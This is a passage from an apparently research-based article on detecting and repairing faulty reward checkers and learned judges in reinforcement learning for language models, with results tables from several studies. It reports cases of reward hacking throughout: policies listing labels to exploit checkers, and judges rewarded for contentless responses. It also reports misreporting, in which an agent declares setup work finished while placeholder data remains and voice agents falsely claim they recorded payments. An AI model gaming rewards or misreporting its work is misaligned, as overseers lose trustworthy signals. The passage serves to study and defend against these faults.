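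Exploits also have an advantage when reward is hard to earn honestly. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 listed answers at the ten easiest levels of the train tasks and 458 at the ten hardest. Deng and colleagues found that presenting easy problems first made exploits take over sooner than many other orders did. They suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when few correct rollouts compete with the exploits. Four orders designed to avoid this delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders.

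Difficulty alone doesn't produce the behaviour, though. GPT-4o solved only 1% of the hardest train tasks and never listed labels. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini solved 8% of those tasks and didn't list labels either. At high effort it solved 44% of them, but it listed labels more than 80 times over the whole benchmark. Helff and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps a model find shortcuts as well as solutions.

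A short training run can hide the problem. If the train experiment had stopped at step 200, the usual checker would have looked sound. OLMo-3-32B never listed labels on the benchmark, while OLMo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning under the same setup, did so on 13 of the 1,000 tasks. Zhang's 800-step runs were longer than the train experiment, but the number of steps is a poor basis for comparison because those runs used models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters and returned to each exercise only about six times.

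The MBPP result is therefore limited reassurance about checkers that a model writes in bulk. One model's checkers can share an oversight even if each is a separate program. For example, GPT-6-astra left the same harmless query off its list for two banking tasks, so the checkers rejected correct work. If a shared oversight made checkers accept wrong work instead, the policy could earn reward for the same mistake on many tasks, much as it did with the train tasks.

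## Finding and repairing bad checks before and during training

A developer can run a checker on a handful of solutions in minutes, but it may take hundreds of training steps before a policy's behavior makes a wrong reward apparent. In the train experiment, the usual checker looked sound until about step 250. The quickest fixes are therefore those made before training, and fixes made during training mostly deal with errors that earlier tests missed.

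### Four runs before training

A developer can run a new checker on four kinds of input, each of which exposes a different fault.

| Input | Faults it exposes | Faults it misses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched starting state | Tests that pass before any work | All-reject checkers, impossible tasks | Nothing extra |
| Reference solution | All-reject checkers, many impossible tasks | Checkers that accept only that solution, or accept anything | One correct solution |
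| Valid alternatives | Conditions the task never imposed | Conditions that none of the alternatives breaks | Correct solutions that differ on purpose |
| Known wrong solutions | Missing conditions | Mistakes nobody thought to try | Solutions confirmed to be wrong |

For checkers written by models, running the checker on a correct solution is probably the most useful test for the effort it takes. Checkers that rejected every solution caused most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed, and one correct solution per task would have exposed all of them. But for a new task, a model usually has to write that solution too. If the checker rejects it, the fault may lie in the solution, the checker or the environment, and someone has to find out which.

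A developer could reject any checker that has never accepted a complete solution. This rule would have stopped eight of the 16 faulty checkers that Yin and colleagues traced to unjustified conditions, but only a different valid solution could have exposed the other eight. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each of the checker's conditions to the instructions, the tool definitions or the rules of the environment. The developer then writes one solution that differs in a way the task permits, and another that breaks a single requirement. For example, a checker written by Qwen3.7 Plus treated an omitted optional argument as empty instead of filling in its documented default. Every correct solution in the model's own tests supplied that argument, and a test that left it out would have revealed the mistake. Yin and colleagues didn't measure how well this procedure works.

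A model told to attack the checker can supply wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* did this on the SWE-bench Verified tasks described earlier and on 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, another set of repository repairs. With one attempt per task, the model found a wrong patch that passed on 5 of the 20 R2E-Gym tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, repeated attempts exposed more weak test suites than single attempts did, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that a suite is sound.

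The flagged tasks also seem to inflate scores. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models' pass rate was 14.14 percentage points higher on flagged tasks than on unflagged tasks that people had rated equally hard. Lenient tests could explain this gap, but the flagged tasks might instead be easier in ways the ratings don't capture.

### A worked screening of 267 tasks

Yin and colleagues couldn't grade model-written checkers without trustworthy ones to compare them with. They therefore screened the checkers that came with their source benchmarks, using correct and wrong solutions that they had labelled in advance. The screening had six checks:

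1. **Replay.** Run the checker on every labelled solution and compare its verdict with the label.
2. **Repeatability.** Run it again from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
3. **Provenance.** Link every recorded verdict to the exact solution and checker version that produced it.
4. **Consistency.** Within a task, two solutions that look identical to the checker must not have opposite labels.
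5. **Trivial checkers.** The wrong solutions must expose a checker that accepts everything, the correct ones must expose a checker that rejects everything, and the valid alternatives must expose one that accepts only the reference solution.
6. **Mutation testing.** Deliberately break one condition in the checker. The verdict on at least one solution must change.

The fifth and sixth checks test the labelled solutions rather than the checker. Suppose a checker for a calendar task requires the right title and the right day, and a mutation removes the test for the day. If no labelled solution puts the meeting on the wrong day, the checker's verdicts stay the same, and the developer learns that the collection needs such a solution. Yin and colleagues made 1,410 of these mutations, about six per retained task. The labelled solutions detected all of them, and a crash didn't count as a detection.

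When a label and a verdict disagreed, the researchers went back to the task's requirements to decide which was wrong. They excluded 45 of the 267 tasks because of confirmed defects in the source material:

- In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes.
- Another Terminal-Bench task treated a browser that failed to start as evidence that a web page was safe, and another gave opposite verdicts on the same solution.
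- Five function-calling tasks had answer keys that contradicted the rules about leaving out default arguments.
- In three SWE-bench tasks, the software misread part of the test output and gave full credit to an empty report, so a patch that changed nothing could pass.

The researchers had taken only these 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. One fault in a shared program caused 35 of the 45 exclusions, so the overall exclusion rate of 17% makes defects look more widespread than they were. Without Terminal-Bench, the rate is 3.5% (8 of 230). A single correction to the program might have saved most of the 35 tasks, but Yin and colleagues removed them.

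The procedure requires a lot of labelling. The final benchmark has about 22 labelled solutions per task, so a developer with 10,000 generated tasks would need over 200,000. The procedure can also miss two kinds of error. If whoever writes the labels misreads a task in the same way as the checker's author, replay finds no disagreement. Mutation testing can only break conditions that the checker already contains, so it can't reveal a condition that the author forgot. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between labels and verdicts doesn't prove that either is right.

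### Auditing the environment

Agent tasks can fail before the checker runs because the software around them is broken. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) built environments from 200 real applications, including medical imaging and accounting software. An agent wrote the installation scripts and gathered evidence that the software worked, such as screenshots and logs. But it sometimes declared the work finished when it had used placeholder data or left the program on a setup screen.

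A second agent, the auditor, compared the evidence with a quality checklist, inspected the scripts and, where necessary, ran the software. It sent a list of faults back to the first agent, and the two repeated the cycle. Across 10 applications, an auditor using a different model from the first agent found an average of 2.1 more issues per environment than one using the same model. Most of the additional issues were minor, and both auditors caught every critical fault. In one medical laboratory system, the auditor using the same model accepted the patient records as realistic, but the other auditor read the script and found invented values with comments that attributed them to public health agencies.

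In a separate step, a model wrote 75 tasks per application from five carefully built examples. The pipeline then launched each task and used a vision model to check whether the opening screen matched the task's description. In a test on 10 applications, 88.9% of tasks passed this check when the task-writing model had seen the examples and 55.2% when it had not. Across the 200 applications, 12,103 of about 16,000 tasks remained after this filter and the removal of duplicates.

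Neither step tests whether the reward is right. Aggarwal and colleagues had a model write scripts to score the final state of a task. The scripts agreed with human graders on only 43.3% of 60 attempts, mostly because they couldn't read the files the agent had produced.

Zhang and colleagues checked and repaired the structure of their generated websites before training. Ordinary code checked for unreachable pages, broken links and invalid records. Language models then checked for implausible content, contradictions between pages, and tasks that could not be completed. Each report gave the fault's location and severity, and the system repaired faults in order of dependency, so it added a missing page before the links to it. The system repeated these checks and repairs until no critical fault remained and every task had a working sequence of actions.

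Three rounds removed about two thirds of the defects, and further rounds helped little. The process took 18 minutes per site, or about 150 hours for all 500. Simple rules took half a minute but lowered human success on the tasks by almost ten points, to 27.2%. Asking one model to find every kind of fault took 12 minutes and made 70.4% of tasks solvable, compared with 94.8% for the full process.

When the policy submitted a form on one of these sites, a language model proposed the change to the database, and a validator allowed it only if it altered the permitted fields and kept the records consistent. Without the validator, 93.9% of tasks were still solvable, but the share of changes that broke a rule rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the policy's success on unseen sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%. A site can therefore pass every test before training and still give wrong feedback when the policy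 uses it.

A solvable task can also have a wrong completion condition. If the condition for a delivery task mistakenly checks the billing address, the task counts as solvable as long as some sequence of clicks changes that address.

### Sixteen samples per exercise

A developer with thousands of test suites can't inspect them all and needs to know which to repair first. Zhang tested a simple way to rank them before the MBPP training runs. For each exercise, the untrained model wrote 16 programs, which Zhang ran against both the original tests and the larger set. An exercise's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the larger set. If 8 programs pass the original tests and 2 of those fail the larger set, leakiness is 0.25.

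This measure predicted where false rewards would later occur. Across 216 exercises, its rank correlation with the share of training rewards that went to false positives was 0.80 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation was 0.79 after Zhang adjusted for difficulty, and 0.81 and 0.70 for two other models. The audit flagged 77 of the 250 training exercises, so a developer could have put off reviewing more than two thirds of the test suites.

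The method is weakest where the policy rarely succeeds. Three exercises, one for each model, had a measured leakiness of zero, but more than half of their rewards went to false positives. Of the 16 programs for each exercise, only 1, 4 and 1 had passed the original tests. If one program passes and it is correct, the true leakiness could still be as high as 0.98 at the usual level of confidence. An exercise with no passing programs gets no score. As training makes such exercises solvable, their leaks would start rewarding wrong programs without warning, so it would make sense to repeat the audit with the current policy.

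The ranking also requires a stronger test suite for comparison. A developer who already has one could train on it, so the audit is more useful as a guide to where stronger tests are worth writing. The stronger suite can be wrong too, and Zhang confirmed only about half of the false positives as real bugs. The audit adds little compute to a large training run. Zhang's experiment generated 4,000 programs, 16 for each of 250 exercises, compared with about 6,400 rollouts in a whole training run, but a run like DeepSeek's used millions of rollouts.

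### What filters throw away

Many developers delete doubtful tasks rather than repair them. A common rule keeps a task only if a strong model solves it or if several attempts agree on the answer. This removes many broken tasks, because attempts at an ambiguous or impossible question tend to fail or give different answers, but it also removes hard tasks.

DeepMath-103K keeps a question only if three model-written answers are identical, a rule that discards hard questions more often than easy ones. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gives three correct answers with probability 0.9³, or 73%. At 50% the probability is 12.5%, and at 30% it is under 3%. If the model makes the same mistake on a question 90% of the time, the question also passes 73% of the time, with the wrong key, unless the source supplies an answer that contradicts it.

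Filtering by success discards a lot of material. To collect examples for a small model to imitate, Aggarwal and colleagues had a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, attempt each of about 10,000 tasks up to four times. They kept only successes, which left roughly 2,000. About four fifths of the tasks contributed nothing, and the success rate doesn't distinguish the broken tasks from those that were too hard.

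OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the audit discussed earlier, in which reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. A filter that dropped all 138 would cut the benchmark by 28%, and the 56 sound tasks it lost would be among the hardest. A filter that dropped only tasks o3 never solved would lose fewer sound tasks. People had already curated these evaluation tasks, so the proportions in a generated training set could be quite different.

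Xu and colleagues' experiments give a rough measure of how filtering out hard-to-check questions affects the policy. Using the same matcher, they trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 5,000 questions from DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly plain numbers or simple expressions, and on 5,000 questions from Big-Math that matchers often misjudge. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions with answers that are hard to check by rule, the DeepScaleR policy scored 53.01% and the Big-Math policy scored 58.64%, despite its less reliable rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 55.82% and 62.65%, respectively.

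Excluding awkward answers from training seems to leave a policy worse at the questions that have them. But the two training sets differ in more than the form of their answers, and half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, which gives the policy trained with awkward answers an advantage. On the AMC competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.63% after training on the easily checked questions and 48.19% after training on the other set.

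A developer can limit the bias by sending failed tasks to a reviewer instead of deleting them. OpenAI did this for its 138 tasks, but few developers could afford to review 100,000 tasks this way.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

Once training starts, a developer can still correct individual verdicts. Xu and colleagues' TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that judges whether the policy's answer is correct, given the question and the key. The rule-based matcher runs first, and TinyV checks only the answers that the matcher rejects. This order suits mathematics, where matchers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. It also keeps the added computation small, at 6% of that needed to train without TinyV.

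Xu and colleagues trained TinyV on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong. Some came from the rejections they had collected on Big-Math, and others were answers that a larger model had rewritten and two models had labelled. They then trained two policies on 5,000 questions known to produce false negatives.

| Policy | Check | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
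|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Matcher only | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Matcher, then TinyV | 68.68% | 73.40% | 43.37% | 32.40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Matcher only | 62.65% | 79.80% | 48.19% | 38.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Matcher, then TinyV | 69.08% | 80.80% | 53.01% | 37.00% |

The gains are clear only on HardVerify-Math, and the changes on the other tests are mixed and mostly about a point. The training questions favoured TinyV because the researchers chose ones the matcher had failed on, so the improvement on an ordinary dataset would probably be smaller.

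Part of the benefit comes from questions that would otherwise give no training signal. Early in training, the matcher found no correct rollout for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the researchers' larger models. On the 15% of questions where only the larger models found a correct rollout, the policy had succeeded at least once but received no reward.

A second check that runs only on rejected answers can correct false negatives but can't remove false positives, and it adds a false positive whenever it accepts a wrong answer. Suppose the matcher accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and the second check accepts 90% of the correct answers that reach it and 5% of the wrong ones. Adding the second check raises TPR from 0.80 to 0.98, the false positive rate from 0 to 0.05, and J from 0.80 to 0.93. But on a question that the policy solves 2% of the time, 1,000 rollouts now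 earn about 20 deserved rewards and 49 undeserved ones, compared with 16 deserved and none undeserved from the matcher alone. The second check therefore needs a very low error rate on wrong answers if the questions are hard. A policy could also learn to write wrong answers that the check accepts.

A wrong key defeats both checks, because TinyV compares the answer with the same key.

### Replacing keys as the policy improves

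Yang and colleagues proposed a method for wrong keys, called online label refinement. It relies on their finding that, early in training, a policy's most common answer improves on mislabelled questions as well as sound ones. After an initial phase in which it only collects data, the method replaces a question's key with the policy's most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of rollouts giving the most common answer has been rising over the passes through the data. The method fits a straight line to the shares and checks that its slope is above a threshold.
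- The current most common answer is also the one that has led most often so far, which excludes brief leaders.

Suppose an answer key lists 21 when the correct answer is 12. Over four passes, 12 is the most common answer every time, appearing in 3, 4, 5 and then 6 of 8 rollouts. Because 12 stays in the lead and its share rises by an eighth per pass, the method replaces 21 with 12 in the key. This adds almost no computing time, because the rollouts already exist.

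Yang and colleagues tested the method on the 800 questions with corrupted labels described earlier. With unreachable wrong labels on half the questions, it raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9, about the score with only 10% wrong labels. At 10%, the gain was 0.4 points. Averaged over all noise levels, the method added 3.6 points on mathematics and 3.3 on other subjects when the wrong labels were unreachable, and 3.9 and 4.6 points when the policy could match them.

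The theory also predicts that the method raises the share of wrong labels a policy can tolerate from ρ to ρ / (1 − Δ), where Δ is the probability that a mislabelled question meets both conditions. For example, if ρ is a third and the method corrects a quarter of the mislabelled questions, the limit rises to four ninths.

The theory doesn't cover a key that contains the policy's most common mistake. That mistake becomes more common with each visit, so it meets both conditions and the method keeps the wrong key. The experiment may understate this danger, because its reachable wrong labels could change from visit to visit. The method can also replace a correct key with a common wrong answer.

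The method needs short answers that a program can count, so it doesn't transfer easily to coding or agent tasks, where two correct rollouts may have nothing obvious in common.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

The last group of remedies leaves the verdicts alone and changes what they are worth. Since a noisy check pays FPR + J × true reward on average, a developer who knows both numbers can solve for the true reward:

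corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

The backward correction subtracts the check's FPR from each reward and divides the result by J, which is TPR − FPR. The first section's check has a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.10, so J is 0.65. An accepted rollout gets (1 − 0.10) / 0.65, or +1.38, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.10) / 0.65, or −0.15. A correct rollout passes three times in four, so on average it earns 0.75 × 1.38 − 0.25 × 0.15 = 1, while a wrong one earns 0.10 × 1.38 − 0.90 × 0.15 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect check would give, but individual rewards vary more, and the variation grows as J shrinks. At J = 0.1, the rewards for passing and failing differ by 10.

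The forward correction, which Cai and colleagues also derived, weights the update instead of reconstructing the reward. It requires only the false negative rate, which is 0.25 here. An accepted rollout gets a weight of +0.25 and a rejected one gets −0.75. The average weight is then 0 for correct rollouts and −0.65 for wrong ones, so the expected update has the same direction as with a perfect check but is J times as large.

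Under GRPO, neither formula changes anything if the developer applies it to the rewards before GRPO computes the advantages. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any shift or positive rescaling applied to the whole group. Suppose a check accepts 3 of 8 rollouts. Rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. The corrected rewards of +1.38 and −0.15 have a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.74, so they give the same advantages. The corrections can matter in algorithms that skip the subtraction or the division, or if the developer applies them later in the calculation.

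The rates are also hard to estimate. Estimating a TPR of 0.75 to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 290 correct rollouts, identified by a more reliable method than the check itself. The estimate also goes out of date as the policy's mistakes change during training. Klear-CodeTest, for example, caught a smaller share of a strong model's wrong programs than of a weak one's.

A single pair of average rates also doesn't describe individual questions when the errors depend on the question. If a key is wrong and 30% of wrong rollouts match it, that question has a TPR of 0, an FPR of 0.30 and a J of −0.30. The average rates still give +1.38 to each rollout that matches the wrong key and −0.15 to each correct one, so the correction rewards the mistake more strongly. The question's own rates would give the right result, with (1 − 0.30) / −0.30, or −2.33, for a match and +1 for everything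 else. But a developer who knew those rates would already know that the key was wrong and could replace it. The problem with average rates is consistent with Zhu and Kang's finding that the forward correction didn't fix training on wrong keys even when they supplied the true noise rate.

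## Is a model-written checker better than a learned judge?

Instead of repairing a checker or allowing for its errors, a developer can have a learned judge grade every rollout. A judge needs no separate program for each task, and it may recognise a correct solution that nobody foresaw. But it can use only the evidence in its prompt, and it may give the same rollout different verdicts. Some researchers have compared how often checkers and judges agree with people, and others have trained policies on each kind of reward. The results depend on the tasks and on how much work went into the checker.

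### The same 120 desktop runs

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 tasks for agents that operate 33 desktop applications, including browsers, office software and drawing programs. For each application, a coding agent wrote a Python module that reads the program's state through the most reliable channel available, such as a browser's debugging interface, a settings database or a saved document. Each task has about seven checks on that state, and the reward is the share of checks that pass.

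The researchers had human annotators grade 120 finished runs, then graded the same runs with the checkers and with a learned judge, using the same checklist for both. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence for each item. It then graded the item from screenshots of those steps, and could request more screenshots. The checkers agreed with the annotators' overall verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks, and the judge agreed with it on 95. On individual checklist items, the checkers agreed with the annotators 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%.

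The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The checker disagreed with the annotators on 7 tasks, and the judge disagreed with them on 25. Even if no task was in both groups, two equally good graders would produce a split that uneven only about once in 500 comparisons.

A five-point gap in error rates on items became a 15-point gap on tasks because a task succeeds only if every item does. If errors were independent, an item error rate of 2.7% would make about 17% of verdicts wrong on tasks with seven items, and a rate of 7.8% would make about 43% wrong. The actual figures were 6% and 21%, so the errors must have clustered on the same tasks or fallen on tasks that had failed anyway.

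Wei and colleagues attribute the judge's errors mainly to agent mistakes that are barely visible on the screen. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. The screenshot then looks almost right, but a program that reads the cells finds the mistake. The judge also did badly on terminal tasks, where much of the output had scrolled out of view.

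The comparison used checkers that had already gone through a repair process. In that process, a strong agent attempted some easy and medium tasks in each application. A language model graded each run item by item, and the checker graded the final state of the same run. When the two disagreed, the system determined which was wrong and revised the checker's code if the checker was at fault. The two disagreed on 159 of 450 tasks. The researchers traced 76 of these disagreements to the checker, and the system fixed 68 of them within three attempts.

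Before the repairs, the checkers matched the annotators on 85.2% of the 120 tasks, or about 102, which would put them only about seven tasks ahead of the judge. A lead that small could be luck. More than half of the final lead therefore came from repairs, and a learned judge helped to find the faults. A judge that errs on a fifth of tasks can still help find faults, because its disagreement with a checker only starts an investigation. The method misses any fault on which the checker and judge make the same mistake.

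Two other features of the experiment favoured the checker. First, it read the application's state, while the judge had only the action log and screenshots, so the result partly compares two kinds of evidence. Second, the researchers had removed 17 generated tasks that code couldn't fully check. In a drawing program, for example, code can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to determine whether it connects the right two boxes. The pipeline was already biased towards tasks with inspectable outcomes, so the 17 removals understate how often desktop work calls for visual judgement.

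### Different mistakes about the same telephone calls

Code loses its advantage when the evidence is speech. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that answer billing calls for a fictional energy company. The authors work for Veris AI, which makes the simulation platform. A check might test whether the agent stated the right balance, or quoted the terms of a payment plan before creating one.

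In a trial run of 97 calls, they applied the same 744 checks with a program and with two language models. The program used text patterns and a parser for spoken numbers. Each model received the value to look for, the tolerance, the topic and the relevant part of the call. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with the program on 99.1% of checks and GPT-5.6-luna on 98.9%. The table groups the checks by the evidence they need.

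| Evidence | Checks | Disagreements, terra | Disagreements, luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls or their results | 248 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool calls and the order of turns | 34 | 2 | 1 |
| Speech, sometimes with tool results | 462 | 4 | 6 |

When Meyer and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, they found the model right in 7 cases and the program right in 8. The program's errors all came from parsing speech. For example, it mistook a postal code for a quantity, and the number of instalments for the length of a plan in months. The models missed evidence. One overlooked that an agent had switched a setting off and on again, and another returned a verdict that contradicted its own quotation. Both methods can be wrong on the same check, so an agreement rate of 99% doesn't mean either is 99% accurate.

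Changing the judge's instructions and evidence made a larger difference. An earlier judge, which had to decide whether a call satisfied requirements written in ordinary prose, agreed with the program on 76 of 88 calls. With explicit checks and matching excerpts, agreement rose to 85. Because the researchers changed both at once, they can't separate the two effects. The better judge also depended on someone having written down exactly what to check, which is much of the work of writing a checker.

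The main experiment used a language model as the only judge. The researchers audited 228 calls, many chosen because they looked suspicious, and found that the judge had wrongly failed 44 and wrongly passed one. The most common causes were stale markers in the record of the call and misapplied tolerances.

The simulated callers show how a judge can err when it has too little evidence. Each caller, itself a language model, could hear the agent but couldn't see what it did to the account. Callers said they got what they wanted on 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls failed verification. If the agent falsely said it had recorded a payment, the caller couldn't tell. A learned judge that reads only a policy's final message has the same limitation.

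### Lenient judges and cautious ones

The error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggest that a rule checks mathematical answers better than a learned judge does. On MATH-500, the rule-based matcher mentioned earlier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A learned judge on the same benchmark rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

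The difference grows on hard questions. Suppose the policy solves a question in 5% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 rollouts, the matcher would reward 45 correct ones and no wrong ones. The judge would reward 42 correct and 319 wrong ones, so about seven eighths of its rewards would go to wrong answers.

Judges can also be stricter than a human grader. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 565 tasks built from scientific code repositories, such as estimating temperatures across Germany from 73 weather stations. GPT-5.2 checked whether each task's reference solution had produced complete and plausible output. One author independently graded 52 outputs and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 48. In the other four cases, GPT-5.2 had rejected an output that the author accepted.

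The reported rates imply that the author accepted 31 outputs and rejected 21, and that the judge accepted 27 of the 31 and none of the 21. With only 21 bad outputs, the judge's actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 13%. Its strictness may come from its instructions, which were to reject any task with a missing, empty or implausible file. Being strict suits this job because a false rejection only makes the dataset smaller. If the same judge were used as a training reward, it would withhold credit from about one in eight correct rollouts.

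Moussa and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a grading script for each task. The model first planned which outputs to inspect and how much error to allow, then wrote the code. To test the method, they had doctoral students write trusted scripts for 50 tasks, which took 175 hours. Both sets of scripts then graded 424 solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Method of writing the script | Agreement with trusted scripts | TPR | TNR |
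|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then code | 87.5% | 66.1% | 91.0% |
| Without the plan | 74.8% | 3.4% | 86.3% |
| Without previews of the input data | 63.2% | 18.6% | 70.4% |
| Without the reference solution's output | 85.1% | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| One direct request | 86.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

In the last row, every solution was rejected, so the 86.1% agreement means that about 59 of the 424 solutions were correct. The full method's agreement was only 1.4 points higher, but its J was 0.57, compared with 0 for rejecting everything. By the same arithmetic, the full method accepted 39 correct solutions and 33 wrong ones, so nearly half of what it accepted was wrong. These figures don't support Moussa and colleagues' description of the accepted solutions as reliably matching those that the trusted scripts would accept.

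The judge's J of 0.87 is not directly comparable to the scripts' 0.57 because they measure different tasks. The judge checked whether a reference output looked complete and sensible, while the scripts checked whether new solutions were correct. Many of the wrong solutions probably looked sensible too. For tasks that produce a plot, the generated script calls a language model to compare the images, so some of these checkers contain a judge.

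### Training on a judge's verdicts

A grader that agrees with people more often on a fixed set of rollouts may not train a better policy, because the policy changes in response to the grader. Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, with rewards from a matcher, a judge, or both. The judge appears to have been TinyV, the small model from the previous section. The table shows the average single-attempt accuracy over six benchmarks.

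| Policy | Untrained | Matcher | Judge | Matcher, then judge on rejected answers | Matcher and judge, with corrected updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The matcher beat the judge on all four models. With Llama, training on the judge's verdicts made the policy worse than it was before training. DeepScaleR's answers are mostly simple, which suits a matcher, and a larger judge might have done better.

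Adding the judge as a second opinion didn't reliably help either. It raised the average for one model by 0.4 points and lowered it for the other three. This is plausible for a dataset on which the matcher rejects few correct answers, since the judge then has few wrong rejections to correct and can still accept wrong answers.

The last column gives the best result for every model, but the gain can't be credited to the judge alone. In those runs, Cai and colleagues used the judge to estimate the matcher's false negative rate and then applied their forward correction. They also changed the update by giving each rollout the correction's fixed weight instead of comparing it with its group. The matcher-only runs didn't use this update, so some of the gain may come from it.

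A longer run gives the policy more time to find a judge's weak points. DeepSeek limited its use of reward models for this reason. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the fine-tuned judge's scores drifted from the true reward, while a matcher's did not. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge rewarded responses with no content. It also reports that a judge retrained on examples of such responses resisted the problem.

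A judge is especially vulnerable to this because one model grades every task, so a habit that raises the judge's scores can earn reward on thousands of them, much as "python" did in the arithmetic experiments. If the habit also has a negative conditional advantage, the policy may lose abilities it already had. But retraining the judge fixes the weakness on every task at once, which a developer with thousands of separate checkers can't easily do.

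### Judge, code or both for agents

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete comparison of the two for agents. Its pipeline, Agent World Model, used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 simulated services, such as shops and travel sites, each with a database and about 35 tools. GPT-5 also wrote ten tasks per service and, for each task, code that compares the database before and after the agent's work.

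Wang and colleagues expected such code to be brittle. A task may succeed in a way the code doesn't recognise, or a tool may time out halfway through a change. In their preferred method, GPT-5 reads the code's findings and the agent's actions, then chooses one of four verdicts, which sets the reward. A completed task earns 1, a partly completed one earns 0.1, and an agent error or an environment error earns 0.

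They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes using GRPO with three kinds of reward. The judge-only reward was based only on the agent's actions. The code-only reward was based on the database and the agent's final answer, and was always 1 or 0. The third reward combined the two as described. They then tested the trained models on three tool-use benchmarks that they had not used in training.

| Policy | Reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, four attempts | MCP-Universe |
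|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Judge only | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| 4B | Code only | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| 4B | Judge informed by code | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Judge only | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
| 8B | Code only | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| 8B | Judge informed by code | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
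| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Judge only | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| 14B | Code only | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| 14B | Judge informed by code | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

The combined reward gave the best score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied for best in the other. It was also the only reward that improved on the untrained model in every comparison. With either source alone, the 14B policy's single-attempt score on τ²-bench fell by more than five points.

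The judge-only policy scored higher than the code-only policy in 8 of the 12 comparisons that Wang and colleagues report, which contradicts their statement that the judge alone gave the weakest results and that code alone improved on it. Code did better mainly with the 8B policy and on BFCLv3, a test of function calls. Many of the differences are small. The MCP-Universe scores are consistent with a set of 179 tasks, which would make the gap between judge and code only one task for the 4B policy, but nine for the 8B policy.

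The combined reward is the researchers' own method, and they report no repeated training runs for this comparison, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain. It could also give partial credit, which the code-only reward could not. If none of 16 rollouts completes a task but one gets partway, pass-or-fail grading gives all 16 a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. With partial credit, that one rollout might get 0.1 and the others 0. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a lone success would get. Some of the gain may come from this extra signal and not from more accurate verdicts.

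The code in this experiment was also tested less than OpenComputer's. The pipeline regenerates code that fails to run, up to five times, but the researchers describe no step that tests the verdicts against solutions known to be right or wrong. Yin and colleagues found that checkers written without such solutions often reject everything. The code-only result is therefore a fair estimate of how well checkers work straight from the model, but it probably underestimates how well they work after repair.

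The short training runs may favour the judge, because they give a policy little time to discover what the judge will wrongly accept. Runs lasted at most 96 steps of 64 tasks each, drawn from 3,315, so a policy saw each task about twice. The 14B policy trained for only 32 steps, too few to see every task once. The judge beat code on all four scores for that policy, but a longer run might have reversed the result.

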